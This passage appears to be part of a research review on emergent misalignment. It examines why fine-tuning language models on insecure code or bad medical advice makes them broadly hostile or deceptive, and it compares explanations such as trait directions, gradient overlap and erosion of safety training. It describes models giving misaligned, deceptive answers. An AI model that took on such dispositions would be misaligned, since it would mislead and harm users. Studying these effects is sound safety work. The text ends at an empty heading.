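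Drake and Eberstadt compared sizes within one family and found no consistent trend with size. Steering away from the misalignment direction during training on bad medical advice had a larger effect at 7 billion parameters than at 32 billion. With full fine-tuning on the same kind of advice, the misalignment rate was about the same at both sizes, at 24% and 22%. But after training on insecure code with a rank-1 adapter, 10.4% of all answers were misaligned at 32 billion parameters, compared with no more than about 2% at 7 and 14 billion, though there was only one training run per size.

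The result with insecure code looks like the size effect that the abstraction hypothesis is meant to explain, but Drake and Eberstadt did not measure the trait direction in the smaller models during that experiment. They suggest the directions that carry the persona at 32 billion parameters are either absent from the smaller models or not used by this training. Nadaf's results favor the second possibility for the 14-billion-parameter model. It already has a persona subspace that covers code as well as advice, and adding that subspace makes it broadly misaligned. But he found the subspace by telling the model outright that the speaker was reckless. Training on insecure code, which only hints at such a speaker, caused little misalignment, perhaps because the smaller model doesn't connect vulnerable code to the bad character it can represent.

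## Why a broad change can be easier to learn than a narrow one

A model that can represent a reckless adviser could still learn to give bad medical advice without becoming reckless on other subjects. If the abstraction hypothesis is right, training must favor the broad change over the narrow one, and do so more strongly in larger models.

### Forcing a model to learn only the bad advice

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* compares a broad and a narrow solution to the same training problem. According to an early write-up of the experiments, the researchers trained a model with 48 layers, the same number as Qwen2.5-14B, on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

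Mixing the bad medical advice with good advice from other fields did not train the model to give bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

The researchers therefore added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ · KL

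KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's. The researchers computed it on questions from other fields, so it penalizes changes in the model's behavior outside medicine, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general ones. A model can therefore learn a narrow solution. With a smaller λ, the general misalignment sometimes seemed to be gone but came back when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights.

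They then compared the two solutions in three ways.

A solution is efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. The researchers rescaled each finished update to a range of sizes and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger update to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solution's.

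Stability is how well a solution survives random disturbance. The researchers mixed each update x with noise y at right angles to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

If x and y are equally long, this rotates the update without changing its size. At ε = 0.6, 80% of the original update remains. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution whether the researchers trained a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter or a single steering vector.

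Finally, they removed the penalty from a narrow model and kept training on the medical data. The model became broadly misaligned.

The efficiency result is weaker evidence than the model's return to broad misalignment. A penalty usually makes a model fit its main task less well, so a narrow solution found under a penalty would tend to have a higher loss even if a better narrow solution existed. When the model returned to broad misalignment, only the medical examples were influencing training, and they still moved it away from the narrow solution.

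Training sometimes found a narrow solution without any penalty when it made repeated passes through very few distinct examples, about four for a rank-1 adapter or 15 to 25 for a rank-32 one. Perhaps a model can memorize a few answers and needs a general rule only when there are too many to memorize. But the models trained this way gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

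These measurements show that the broad solution is easier to learn, but they don't explain why. The paper also reports that the general misalignment direction has more influence than the narrow one on how the model predicts pre-training text. Pre-training may have given the general direction this influence because texts that are malicious in one respect are often malicious in others. This is also the reason for expecting a broadly bad persona to have a high prior. Model size plays no part in the argument, and the comparison covers only one model.

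### A gate that misfires

One of the researchers has suggested a different reason for the narrow solution's higher loss. A narrowly misaligned model has to identify a question as medical before it gives bad advice, a step that a broadly misaligned model can skip. If the narrow model sometimes fails to identify a medical question, it gives a good answer where the training data has a bad one, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply.

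Suppose, with invented numbers, that the broad model gives each training answer a probability of 50%. Its average loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 60% when its gate opens, but only 0.01% when it doesn't. If the gate fails on 5% of medical questions, the narrow model's average probability is still higher, at 57%. But its average loss is

0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 9.21 ≈ 0.95

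which is well above 0.69. The narrow model would have the lower loss only if its gate failed on fewer than about 2% of medical questions.

A reader of the early write-up objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. A model could also lean toward treating borderline questions as medical, without becoming a model that says it would invite Hitler to dinner. Another reader replied that the gate could add to the loss without failing outright, because a model that assigns only a 95% probability to a question being on the bad-advice topic has to hedge. In the example, hedging would add −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the loss on each such question. That is a tenth of the loss from outright failures, and it would favor the broad solution only if the two models were otherwise about equally good at the task.

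If this explanation is right, the narrow model's extra loss should come mainly from the training questions that look least medical. A larger model should also recognize topics more reliably, so its gate should fail less often and the narrow solution should have less extra loss. This second prediction goes against the abstraction hypothesis, but the experiments did not compare models of different sizes.

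### When gradients overlap

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that fitting a few examples must change a model's outputs on other inputs if the gradients for those inputs overlap enough with the gradients for the examples. The gradient for an input lists how fast the model's output on that input changes with each weight. This is a more general reason that the effects of fine-tuning can spread, since it doesn't depend on a gate or a trait.

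Suppose a model has two weights, and its output is its tendency to answer badly. The gradient of the output is (2, 1) for a coding question and (1, 1) for a question about a marriage. Training has to raise the output on the coding question by 1. Gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1) and stops at a change of (0.4, 0.2), because 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1. The same change raises the output on the marriage question by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, although no training example mentioned marriage.

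A narrow change of (1, −1) would also work here. It raises the coding output by 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the marriage output unchanged, since 1 − 1 = 0. But it is about three times as long as the broad change (1.41 against 0.45), and gradient descent on the coding question alone can't reach it, because every step lies along (2, 1). Adding a penalty on the marriage output would let gradient descent also move in the other direction it needs.

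As in the results on bad medical advice, the narrow solution in this example takes a larger change, and training finds it only under a penalty. The example can also reproduce the return to broad misalignment after the penalty is removed. Training keeps changing the model because the usual loss continues to fall slightly as the model becomes more confident, and without the penalty, each further unit of coding output again brings 0.6 units of marriage output. However, the example doesn't explain why the narrow solution had a higher loss with bad medical advice, since both changes fit the coding question perfectly.

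The theorem extends this calculation to many examples and to nonlinear models. If the weights stay close to where they started, the average squared change on other inputs is at least a constant times

(γ · r / σ)²

where r is how far the outputs on the training examples have to move and σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of training gradients, which measures their strength. The overlap γ is the smallest effect on other inputs that a step of length 1 can have, over all directions that combine the training gradients. In the two-weight example, γ is 1.34, r is 1 and σ is 2.24, so the expression in brackets is 0.6 again.

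Keeping the weight changes small does not protect other outputs from changing. If both gradients were ten times as long, the weights would have to move only a tenth as far, and the marriage output would still rise by 0.6. Awasthi and colleagues confirmed this in a small network with one attention layer. Penalizing movement kept the weights closer to their starting values, but outputs still changed a lot when the inputs had a large overlap. Without the penalty, the average squared change was about 0.006 when two groups of artificial inputs shared none of their six main directions, and 0.149 when they shared all six.

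The theorem should be applied to emergent misalignment with some caution. It assumes a squared loss and only a few training examples. Because γ depends on the direction with the least effect, the guarantee weakens as the dataset grows and may be very weak for 6,000 examples. The theorem also guarantees only that other outputs change, not that they become harmful. In Nadaf's similar measurements of the first training step, even harmless chat overlapped with misaligned answers.

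The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions, so extra parameters alone would probably reduce the spillover. Larger models would change more broadly only if their gradients for code and for marriage shared more structure, which is close to the abstraction hypothesis. In the two-weight case, the narrow change is 1/sin φ times as long as the broad one, where φ is the angle between the gradients. That ratio is 1.15 when cos φ is 0.5 and 3.2 when it is 0.95. If the hypothesis is right, the narrow change should therefore be longer relative to the broad one in a larger model. Awasthi and colleagues measured no effect of size, and all their experiments used small models and artificial data.

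### Other routes to the same loss

If ordinary training merely happens to miss a good narrow solution, training differently on the same data might find it. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues looked for such a solution by varying how the learning rate changes during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice for about 300 steps, with learning rates that fell smoothly, fell and restarted, or cycled up and down. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment than the other, and recorded the largest difference in alignment score among these pairs.

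| Test questions | Number | Largest difference (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original emergent-misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 |
| Harmfulness questions | 24 | 14.4 |
| Harmfulness questions | 320 | 1.5 |

The difference shrinks as the number of questions grows, so most of it is probably noise. On the 320 harmfulness questions, training loss and alignment correlated at 0.84, so runs that fit the bad advice better tended to be less aligned. None of the schedules produced a solution that fit the data equally well but spread less.

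This result agrees with the penalty experiments but adds only a little to them. The narrow solution in those experiments had a higher training loss than the broad one, so a search for better alignment at equal or lower loss would have missed it. Changing the schedule is also a mild intervention. Zhang and colleagues report that the loss curves from different schedules mostly ended close together, and they acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution. They tested only one model size, and their result does not predict a size effect.

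A solution that is stable against random noise can still be easy to undo with new data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect depended on a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. So the apparent stability of a broad change depends partly on superficial properties of the data used to test it.

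### Which comes first, the task or the misalignment

If a model learns to write insecure code by becoming malicious, the malice should appear along with the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein checked this by saving each open model about eight times during its 40 or so training steps. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than the model trained on secure code. Then they measured what share of the final insecure-coding habit that version had learned.

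| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Last step without significant misalignment | Share of the task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 32 | 100% |

Where a cell has two entries, each is from a separate training run. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task.

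The results for medical advice were different. Eleven of the 12 models had a version without significant misalignment, but it came between steps 1 and 4, when the training loss had completed an average of 38.6% of its total fall. No model reached 90% before significant misalignment appeared. The two percentages are not comparable, since one measures behavior and the other measures loss, which often falls quickly at the start as a model picks up the style of the answers. But steps 1 to 4 are early by any measure. Some of this early misalignment may also be the trained behavior itself, since the test sentences resemble the medical data. TruthfulQA scores declined significantly later, after an average of 88% of the fall in loss.

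Schreiber and Goldstein describe two patterns of learning. In "generalize first," the task and the broad change develop together, as if the model had learned something like "be deceptive" and wrote insecure code as a special case. In "solve then generalize," the model masters the task, and its behavior elsewhere changes only with further training. They see these as the ends of a spectrum. Of the 13 code-training runs that affected TruthfulQA results, in 11 the model solved the task first. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness was already falling when the model had learned 6% of the task, and the decline tracked task learning throughout (a correlation of 0.89). In the other run of the same model, truthfulness held up until the task was fully learned. Llama-3.1-70B's two runs also followed different patterns, so model size alone can't determine which pattern occurs.

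### Whether late onset counts against a trait

At face value, the results on insecure code favor the accumulation account. The models learned the habit first and acquired the character only when training continued after there was little left to learn. This is a problem for the claim that the broad solution is easier, since training might be expected to find the easier solution first.

However, a trait can grow steadily from the first training step and still produce open hostility only late in training, because hostility requires more of the trait than insecure code does. Suppose a model with a trait of strength x writes insecure code with probability 1/(1 + e^(3 − x)) and gives misaligned answers with probability 1/(1 + e^(9 − x)). The thresholds of 3 and 9 are invented, but hostility should have the higher one because safety training suppresses it most strongly.

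| Trait strength (x) | Insecure code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 50% |

At x = 6, the model has learned about 95% of the task and is rarely misaligned. A researcher would conclude that it learned the task first and generalized later, even though only one quantity changed in this example.

The same table could explain why reducing the learning rate removed about three quarters of GPT-4o's misalignment but very little of its task performance. Schreiber and Goldstein used the lower rate as a substitute for stopping training early, because OpenAI does not release partly trained versions of the models it fine-tunes for customers. If both effects were proportional to the size of the update, as in the two-weight example, they would have shrunk by the same proportion. With thresholds, stopping at x = 6 instead of x = 9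 removes 90% of the misaligned answers but only 5% of the insecure code.

Shrinking an update after training can also affect wanted and unwanted behavior unequally. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems, each paired with a worked explanation from a different problem. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed the update heavily, the score rose to 82.9%, higher than before fine-tuning, and much of the recovery came simply from making the update smaller. This kind of effect can therefore occur without a trait, since the experiment concerned damaged reasoning rather than character.

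The test for early misalignment is also fairly insensitive. Even at the end of training, differences of a point or more on the ten-point scale were sometimes not statistically significant, so a version that counts as safe could have changed noticeably. But in the DeepSeek-V3.1 run that Schreiber and Goldstein plot, the difference stays near zero up to step 8 and then grows sharply, so low statistical power alone doesn't explain the late onset in that run.

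They also tried to bring out hidden misalignment by telling early-stopped models to be evil. With this instruction, 45% of completions from the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 were misaligned, compared with 74% for the fully trained model and 36% for one trained on secure code. Most of the broad change had apparently not happened yet. For Qwen3-235B, three hostile or code-related prompts produced misaligned completions 43 to 48% of the time in the early-stopped model, compared with 52 to 53% in the fully trained model and 21 to 27% in one trained on secure code. Much of the change in Qwen3-235B therefore seems to have been present before the ordinary test could detect it.

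Late onset alone is therefore weak evidence against a trait, but together with the results from the hostile prompts, it counts against one in DeepSeek-V3.1. This matters for the abstraction hypothesis because DeepSeek-V3.1 is among the largest models tested and had the largest effect. It learned nearly all of the coding habit with little sign of a bad character, although under the hypothesis it should have been among the models most inclined to learn the character first.

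The abstraction hypothesis would predict earlier onset in larger models, at least relative to when they learn the task. Schreiber and Goldstein do not report a test of onset against size. In the insecure-code runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned earliest and its base version, which is the same size, became misaligned latest. In the medical-advice runs, the last safe step shows no obvious relation to size. A strong effect reaches statistical significance sooner than a weak one, so if larger models show a stronger effect, that alone could make their onset look earlier.

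### Fewer dimensions in larger models

A finding from 2020 does link model size to how easily fine-tuning works. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers a model really has to adjust to learn a task. They kept the original weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of d numbers, z, which a fixed random projection P spreads across all the weights:

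θ = θ₀ + P(z)

They repeated this with different values of d. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which training reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%.

| Model | Recognizing paraphrases | Recognizing duplicate questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
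| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The larger version of each model needed fewer dimensions on both tasks. The same trend held across a wider set of existing models, although these differed in training as well as size. However, the figures in the table come from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to adjust each layer. Without that feature, BERT-Large needed more dimensions than BERT-Base for paraphrases (2,493 against 1,861). The number of dimensions needed also fell as pre-training went on, so training matters as well as size.

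These models are tiny by current standards, and *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) notes that random projections can be hard to optimize in larger ones. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in Qwen2.5 models learning math by reinforcement learning, using a different method related to LoRA that trains far fewer parameters. Averaged over six math tests, training 16 parameters gave the 3-billion-parameter model about 29% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, while training 13 gave the 7-billion-parameter model about 66%.

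Supervised fine-tuning, which most experiments on emergent misalignment use, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning to perform equally well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from demonstrations has to learn all their details, relevant or not, while in reinforcement learning the reward indicates which details matter. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models.

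David and colleagues measured something similar for supervised fine-tuning, with models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compressed each finished LoRA update and recorded the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement on the training task. The file size depended on the combination of dataset and model, and it could differ widely between models of the same size. For the same math data, a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model needed 0.41 bits per trained parameter, while a math-specialized one of the same size needed 1.03.

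If larger models can learn a task by adjusting fewer numbers, each adjustment may act through something more general, such as a trait. The abstraction hypothesis could then explain why narrow fine-tuning might change larger models more broadly. But the finding fits the opposite prediction equally well. A large model might already have a compact way to represent "bad advice, but only about medicine," so it could also learn the narrow lesson by adjusting only a few numbers. Deciding between these possibilities requires measuring how much the small updates change behavior on unrelated topics in models of different sizes. Neither Aghajanyan and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues measured this, because they tested the models only on the kind of task used in training.

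## Explanations that do without a trait

When a coding question and a question about a marriage produce similar gradients, training on one changes the answers to the other, whether or not a trait causes the similarity. Researchers have proposed more specific explanations: closeness in the model's activations, the fixed tokens that open every conversation, earlier safety training that wears away, and features that overlap because the model has too few dimensions for them. To replace the abstraction hypothesis, another explanation has to account for both why the change is broad and why it seems broader in larger models.

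### Closeness to the training data

Li and colleagues propose that fine-tuning changes behavior most on prompts that the model already represents much like the training data. To test this, they needed many prompts that could plausibly draw a harmful answer. They took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and had a small Qwen model answer each one after instructing it to be evil. They kept the 822 prompts whose answers a judge model scored above 50 out of 100 for evilness.

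They then ran these prompts through each model before fine-tuning it and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in a middle layer. A prompt's distance from the training data is

d = 1 − cos(a, μ)

where a is the prompt's activation and μ is the average activation over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of at most 20, and compared each group's distance with the average evilness of its answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation averaged −0.73, so the nearest prompts drew the most evil answers. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07.

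Grouping makes the relation look stronger than it is for single prompts, because averaging 20 answers removes most of the variation that has nothing to do with distance. If that variation is random, a correlation of r between single prompts becomes about

r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

between groups. A value of −0.22 would become −0.71, close to the average of −0.72 that Li and colleagues report for the ordinary correlation. Distance would then account for only about 5% of the variation between single answers. They also report the best layer for each model, although the pattern held in many layers.

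Some prompts also leave more room for an evil answer than others. A request for advice, for example, is more open-ended than a request to translate a sentence. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, the more open-ended prompts were closer to the training data, which could explain part of the pattern. This wasn't true for insecure code, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar by measuring how fine-tuning moved the activations of training prompts and unrelated test prompts in Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. The 128 main directions of movement on the training prompts reconstructed the movement on the test prompts with a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9. In a middle layer, test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning also moved more like them. The overlap explained 84% of the variation in that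 layer, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, the overlap explained only 26%.

Closeness alone would make larger models change more broadly only if they placed insecure code closer to everyday questions than smaller models do. Li and colleagues did not test for a trend with size, and their 12 main settings cover models with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

Defenders of the abstraction hypothesis can reply that closeness in a middle layer may itself be similarity in meaning. If larger models place two prompts near each other because of what they have in common as acts, then distance is a graded measure of abstraction. One of Li and colleagues' experiments supports this reply. They paraphrased the original eight emergent-misalignment questions or added random tokens at the end, which left the meaning unchanged. Distance then hardly predicted how evil the answers would be,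 with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. They remark that distance seems to be predictive only when prompts differ in meaning.

The same experiment is hard to reconcile with a stable character, though, because a person's malice would not depend on a little random text at the end of a question. Across different random endings, the evilness of the answers to the same question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model.

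### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues also rewrote training data in a new format. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant wrongly answers that the user can't donate. The rewritten version puts this false rule in a program. Another rewrite turned a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos into the return value of a function called preferred_music_style. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, the code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions.

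If a model encoded only the bad intent behind the data, the format should matter little. The usual test questions are conversational, so their similarity to the advice easily explains the result. But rewriting insecure code as advice can also change the content. In one example, the assistant calls a more secure pattern "unnecessary fussiness," whereas the original code contained the same flaw without comment. The advice therefore puts into words the carelessness that a model needs to recognize under the abstraction hypothesis.

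This experiment suggests a good test of the hypothesis. If larger models encode the signal more abstractly, changing the format should weaken the effect less in them than in smaller models. Fine-tuning on insecure code strongly affects GPT-4o but barely affects many smaller models, which fits that prediction, but no one has measured how much a format change weakens the effect at different model sizes.

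### Models told to be evil

If fine-tuning on insecure code turned a model into a generally evil character, the model should behave like one that has been told to be evil. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on the 2,000 unfiltered prompts. They also tested models given eight evil answers in the prompt. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness.

| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
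|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| Average evilness of answers | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

The average for models told to be evil is close to zero (−0.08) because it combines opposite patterns. Olmo showed the same relation to distance when told to be evil as after fine-tuning, while Gemma showed the reverse. The results for evil examples may be weak evidence about character if such examples mainly create a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to continue a pattern.

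The comparison is good evidence that fine-tuning does not replace the assistant with a uniformly evil one. The failure of misalignment directions to transfer between advice and code is further evidence. But the abstraction hypothesis doesn't require a uniform character. An explicit instruction to be evil applies equally to every prompt, while a disposition learned from code could show most strongly in situations that resemble coding, as a person's work habits may only partly carry over to home.

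### Tokens that every conversation shares

Software wraps each question in a template before a chat model receives it. The template starts with the same tokens every time, such as markers for whose turn it is and often a default instruction. The piggyback hypothesis, proposed in June 2026, is that this fixed prefix carries the trained behavior to other topics.

In these models, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations on the prefix are identical whether the question is about code or a marriage. All 6,000 training examples contribute to changing these activations, which affect later tokens in the conversation. In the toy formula s = b + c·t, the prefix takes the place of t, with a connection of 1 to every topic. The main evidence for this explanation is that regularization that limits how much fine-tuning can change the prefix activations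 reduces the spread.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence for a constant shift. The researchers compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, with the originals. For each pair, they averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, but the differences still revealed what that data was about. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model recommended high-growth stocks. An AI agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models when it had access to the differences, and for 39% when it didn't, even with many more chances to question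 the model.

The researchers suggest that a model lowers its training loss by constantly encoding whatever all the examples have in common. They tested this on models trained to believe false facts. Undoing this constant encoding made the models worse at predicting their training data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text. Adding just one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the encoding considerably.

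This makes it plausible that a constant shift carries the misalignment, but some details limit the support for the piggyback hypothesis. The ordinary texts had no chat template, so the shift isn't specific to the template's tokens. For the financial model, the words most closely linked to the shift included "stocks" and "investments," which reflect the topic rather than malice. Minder and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment only in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

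This mechanism doesn't predict that larger models will change more, since the prefix is constant whatever the model's size. The template is also the same for harmful and harmless training data, so it can't explain why GPT-4.1 reacted so differently to ordinary and educational requests for the same insecure code. The prefix could explain how a change spreads to other topics, but not whether the change is toward hostility.

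### A return to the base model

Before developers train it as an assistant, a model will continue almost any text, including hostile text. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code weakens the assistant training that had suppressed such text, so the older behavior returns without the model learning anything new about malice.

Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code. The base and insecure versions gave similar, fairly high probabilities to a harmful answer expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the ordinary assistant gave it a much lower one. He then subtracted the base model's average activation on insecure code from the assistant's and called the result the alignment direction. The insecure version stayed close to the assistant along this direction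 in early layers and moved back toward the base model in later ones.

A model's position along a single line can be misleading, however. Suppose the base model is at (0, 0), the assistant at (1, 0) and the insecure version at (0.5, 3). The insecure version is about three times as far from either of the other two as they are from each other, yet along the line between them it appears to be halfway back to the base model. Giordani also computed the direction from insecure code, which the insecure version had learned to write, so some movement along it is unsurprising.

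His evidence for breadth is more relevant. He examined how assistant training changed the model's activations on insecure code and, separately, on toxic conversations. The main direction of change for toxic conversations closely matched the second most important direction for insecure code. If assistant training suppresses both through a shared direction, fine-tuning on insecure code could weaken that suppression and make the model more hostile in other contexts.

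Giordani also compared the gradients from identical insecure code under ordinary and educational requests, and found that they often pointed in unrelated or opposing directions. This is weaker evidence that the model infers intent than it appears, because he first subtracted the overall average, which exaggerates the opposition. For example, if the average gradients for the two datasets are (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine is 0.98. Subtracting their common average of (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Nadaf, who did not subtract the average, found that the framing changed the first step's push toward misalignment by only about 7%. The gradients show that the model distinguishes the two framings, but not that the framings change it in opposite ways during training.

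### Harmless training also erodes safety

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a few steps of fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training. The model still represents which requests are unsafe, but changes in its late layers disrupt the process that turns this representation into a refusal. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that the first updates may avoid the weights that safety depends on, but the curvature of the loss gradually steers training toward them. In this theory, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time under certain conditions.

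Such a law would produce late misalignment without a trait. Only 1/16 of the final damage would have occurred halfway through training, and about 41% after 80% of training. This resembles what happened in the models that learned to write insecure code long before they became misaligned. It fits the medical experiments badly, because misalignment was already significant within the first few steps.

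Erosion of refusals doesn't explain GPT-4o's behavior. After Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it still refused 98.1% of harmful requests on a standard test, compared with 99.0% after training on secure code. But its accuracy on a test of deception was 26.9%, compared with 50.0% after training on secure code. Defenders of the erosion explanation would have to argue that honesty erodes more easily than refusal.

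Base models are harder for the account to explain, because they have no assistant training to lose. Insecure code affected the largest Llama and DeepSeek base models more than most of the assistants tested. Some base models may have absorbed a little alignment anyway. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained Qwen models already refuse some harmful requests. But this seems unlikely to account for effects of that size.

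Renewed safety training also does not fully restore the original model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless answers. When the system prompt was about coding, the second stage reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. If the first stage had only weakened the model's alignment, it is unclear why the damage would persist in contexts that resemble the insecure code. This is easier to explain if the model had learned a behavior and tied it to that context.

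### Whether erosion grows with size

Unlike closeness or a shared prefix, erosion by itself predicts that larger models will change more. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) trained Qwen models of several sizes on good examples and then on bad ones, using film reviews and a safety dataset. Larger models lost the good behavior faster at first, then more slowly. In a test on three stages of one model, TinyLlama, the effect also grew with the amount of pre-training data.

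One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning moves an aligned model back toward its pretrained state, because training compresses data and pre-training involves vastly more data than alignment does. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compares this to an elastic force, in which the model returns faster the further alignment has moved it from its pretrained state. This could produce a trend with model size even if larger models don't represent anything more abstractly.

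These experiments, though, measured how quickly a model loses a behavior when trained against it, not how far the loss spreads to other topics. They also don't explain the trend that Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code, because subtracting the effect of secure code removed any erosion that both kinds of code cause equally. Explaining the trend by erosion therefore requires saying why insecure code erodes alignment more than secure code does, and why the difference grows with model size. The obvious reason is that larger models are better at recognizing what is wrong with the code, but that is the abstraction hypothesis.

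### The better aligned, the further they fall

Schreiber and Goldstein report one result that seems to support erosion directly. Models that started with higher alignment scores saw their scores fall more during training on insecure code. The correlation between initial score and change was −0.60, and it was the same after they controlled for model size.

A correlation like this can arise from arithmetic alone, because the initial score is also part of the change. Suppose scores before and after training vary equally between models and have a correlation of ρ with each other. The correlation between the initial score and the change is then

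−√((1 − ρ)/2)

If the two scores were unrelated, this would be −0.71. It would be −0.60 if ρ were about 0.28. So the result may show only that initial scores weakly predict final ones, which could happen if training on the same data leaves different models with similar final scores.

A model's initial score also did not predict the difference between its insecure and secure versions (correlation −0.15, p = 0.50). Schreiber and Goldstein therefore acknowledge that well-aligned models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The finding supports erosion as a general risk of fine-tuning, but not as an explanation of emergent misalignment.

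### What safety training leaves behind

Safety training might also change how far later damage spreads. Orgad and colleagues looked for the individual weights that help a model write harmful answers. For a weight W, they computed

I = W · ∂L/∂W

where L is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, then I is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, so the weight was helping to produce the harmful answer. They removed the weights with the strongest effects of this kind, except those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

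Removing about one weight in 100,000 to 200,000 sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers also disabled the model's ability to refuse. Weights they identified from requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and physical harm. The pruned models could still recognize a harmful request and explain its dangers, so understanding harm and producing harmful answers depend partly on different weights.

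The harmful mechanism was much easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models with safety training than in pretrained ones. In OLMo-3-7B, the separation grew gradually during alignment training. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this training compresses the ability to produce harm into a small shared set of weights. If so, narrow fine-tuning that reactivates these weights for one kind of harm could also make the model produce other kinds. A developer who gave its largest models more safety training might then find that narrow fine-tuning changes them more broadly, even if size itself had no effect.

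They also removed weights linked to emergent misalignment before fine-tuning. This reduced misalignment on other topics while the model still learned the narrow behavior. It is clearer evidence that the two changes can be separated than Nadaf's projection, which prevented both. In most cases, removing weights found with one dataset also reduced misalignment from another, which shows that different datasets act through shared components. But a shared set of weights for harmful output is not necessarily a character. Their main experiments used models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and were not designed to compare sizes.

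### Features packed into the same dimensions

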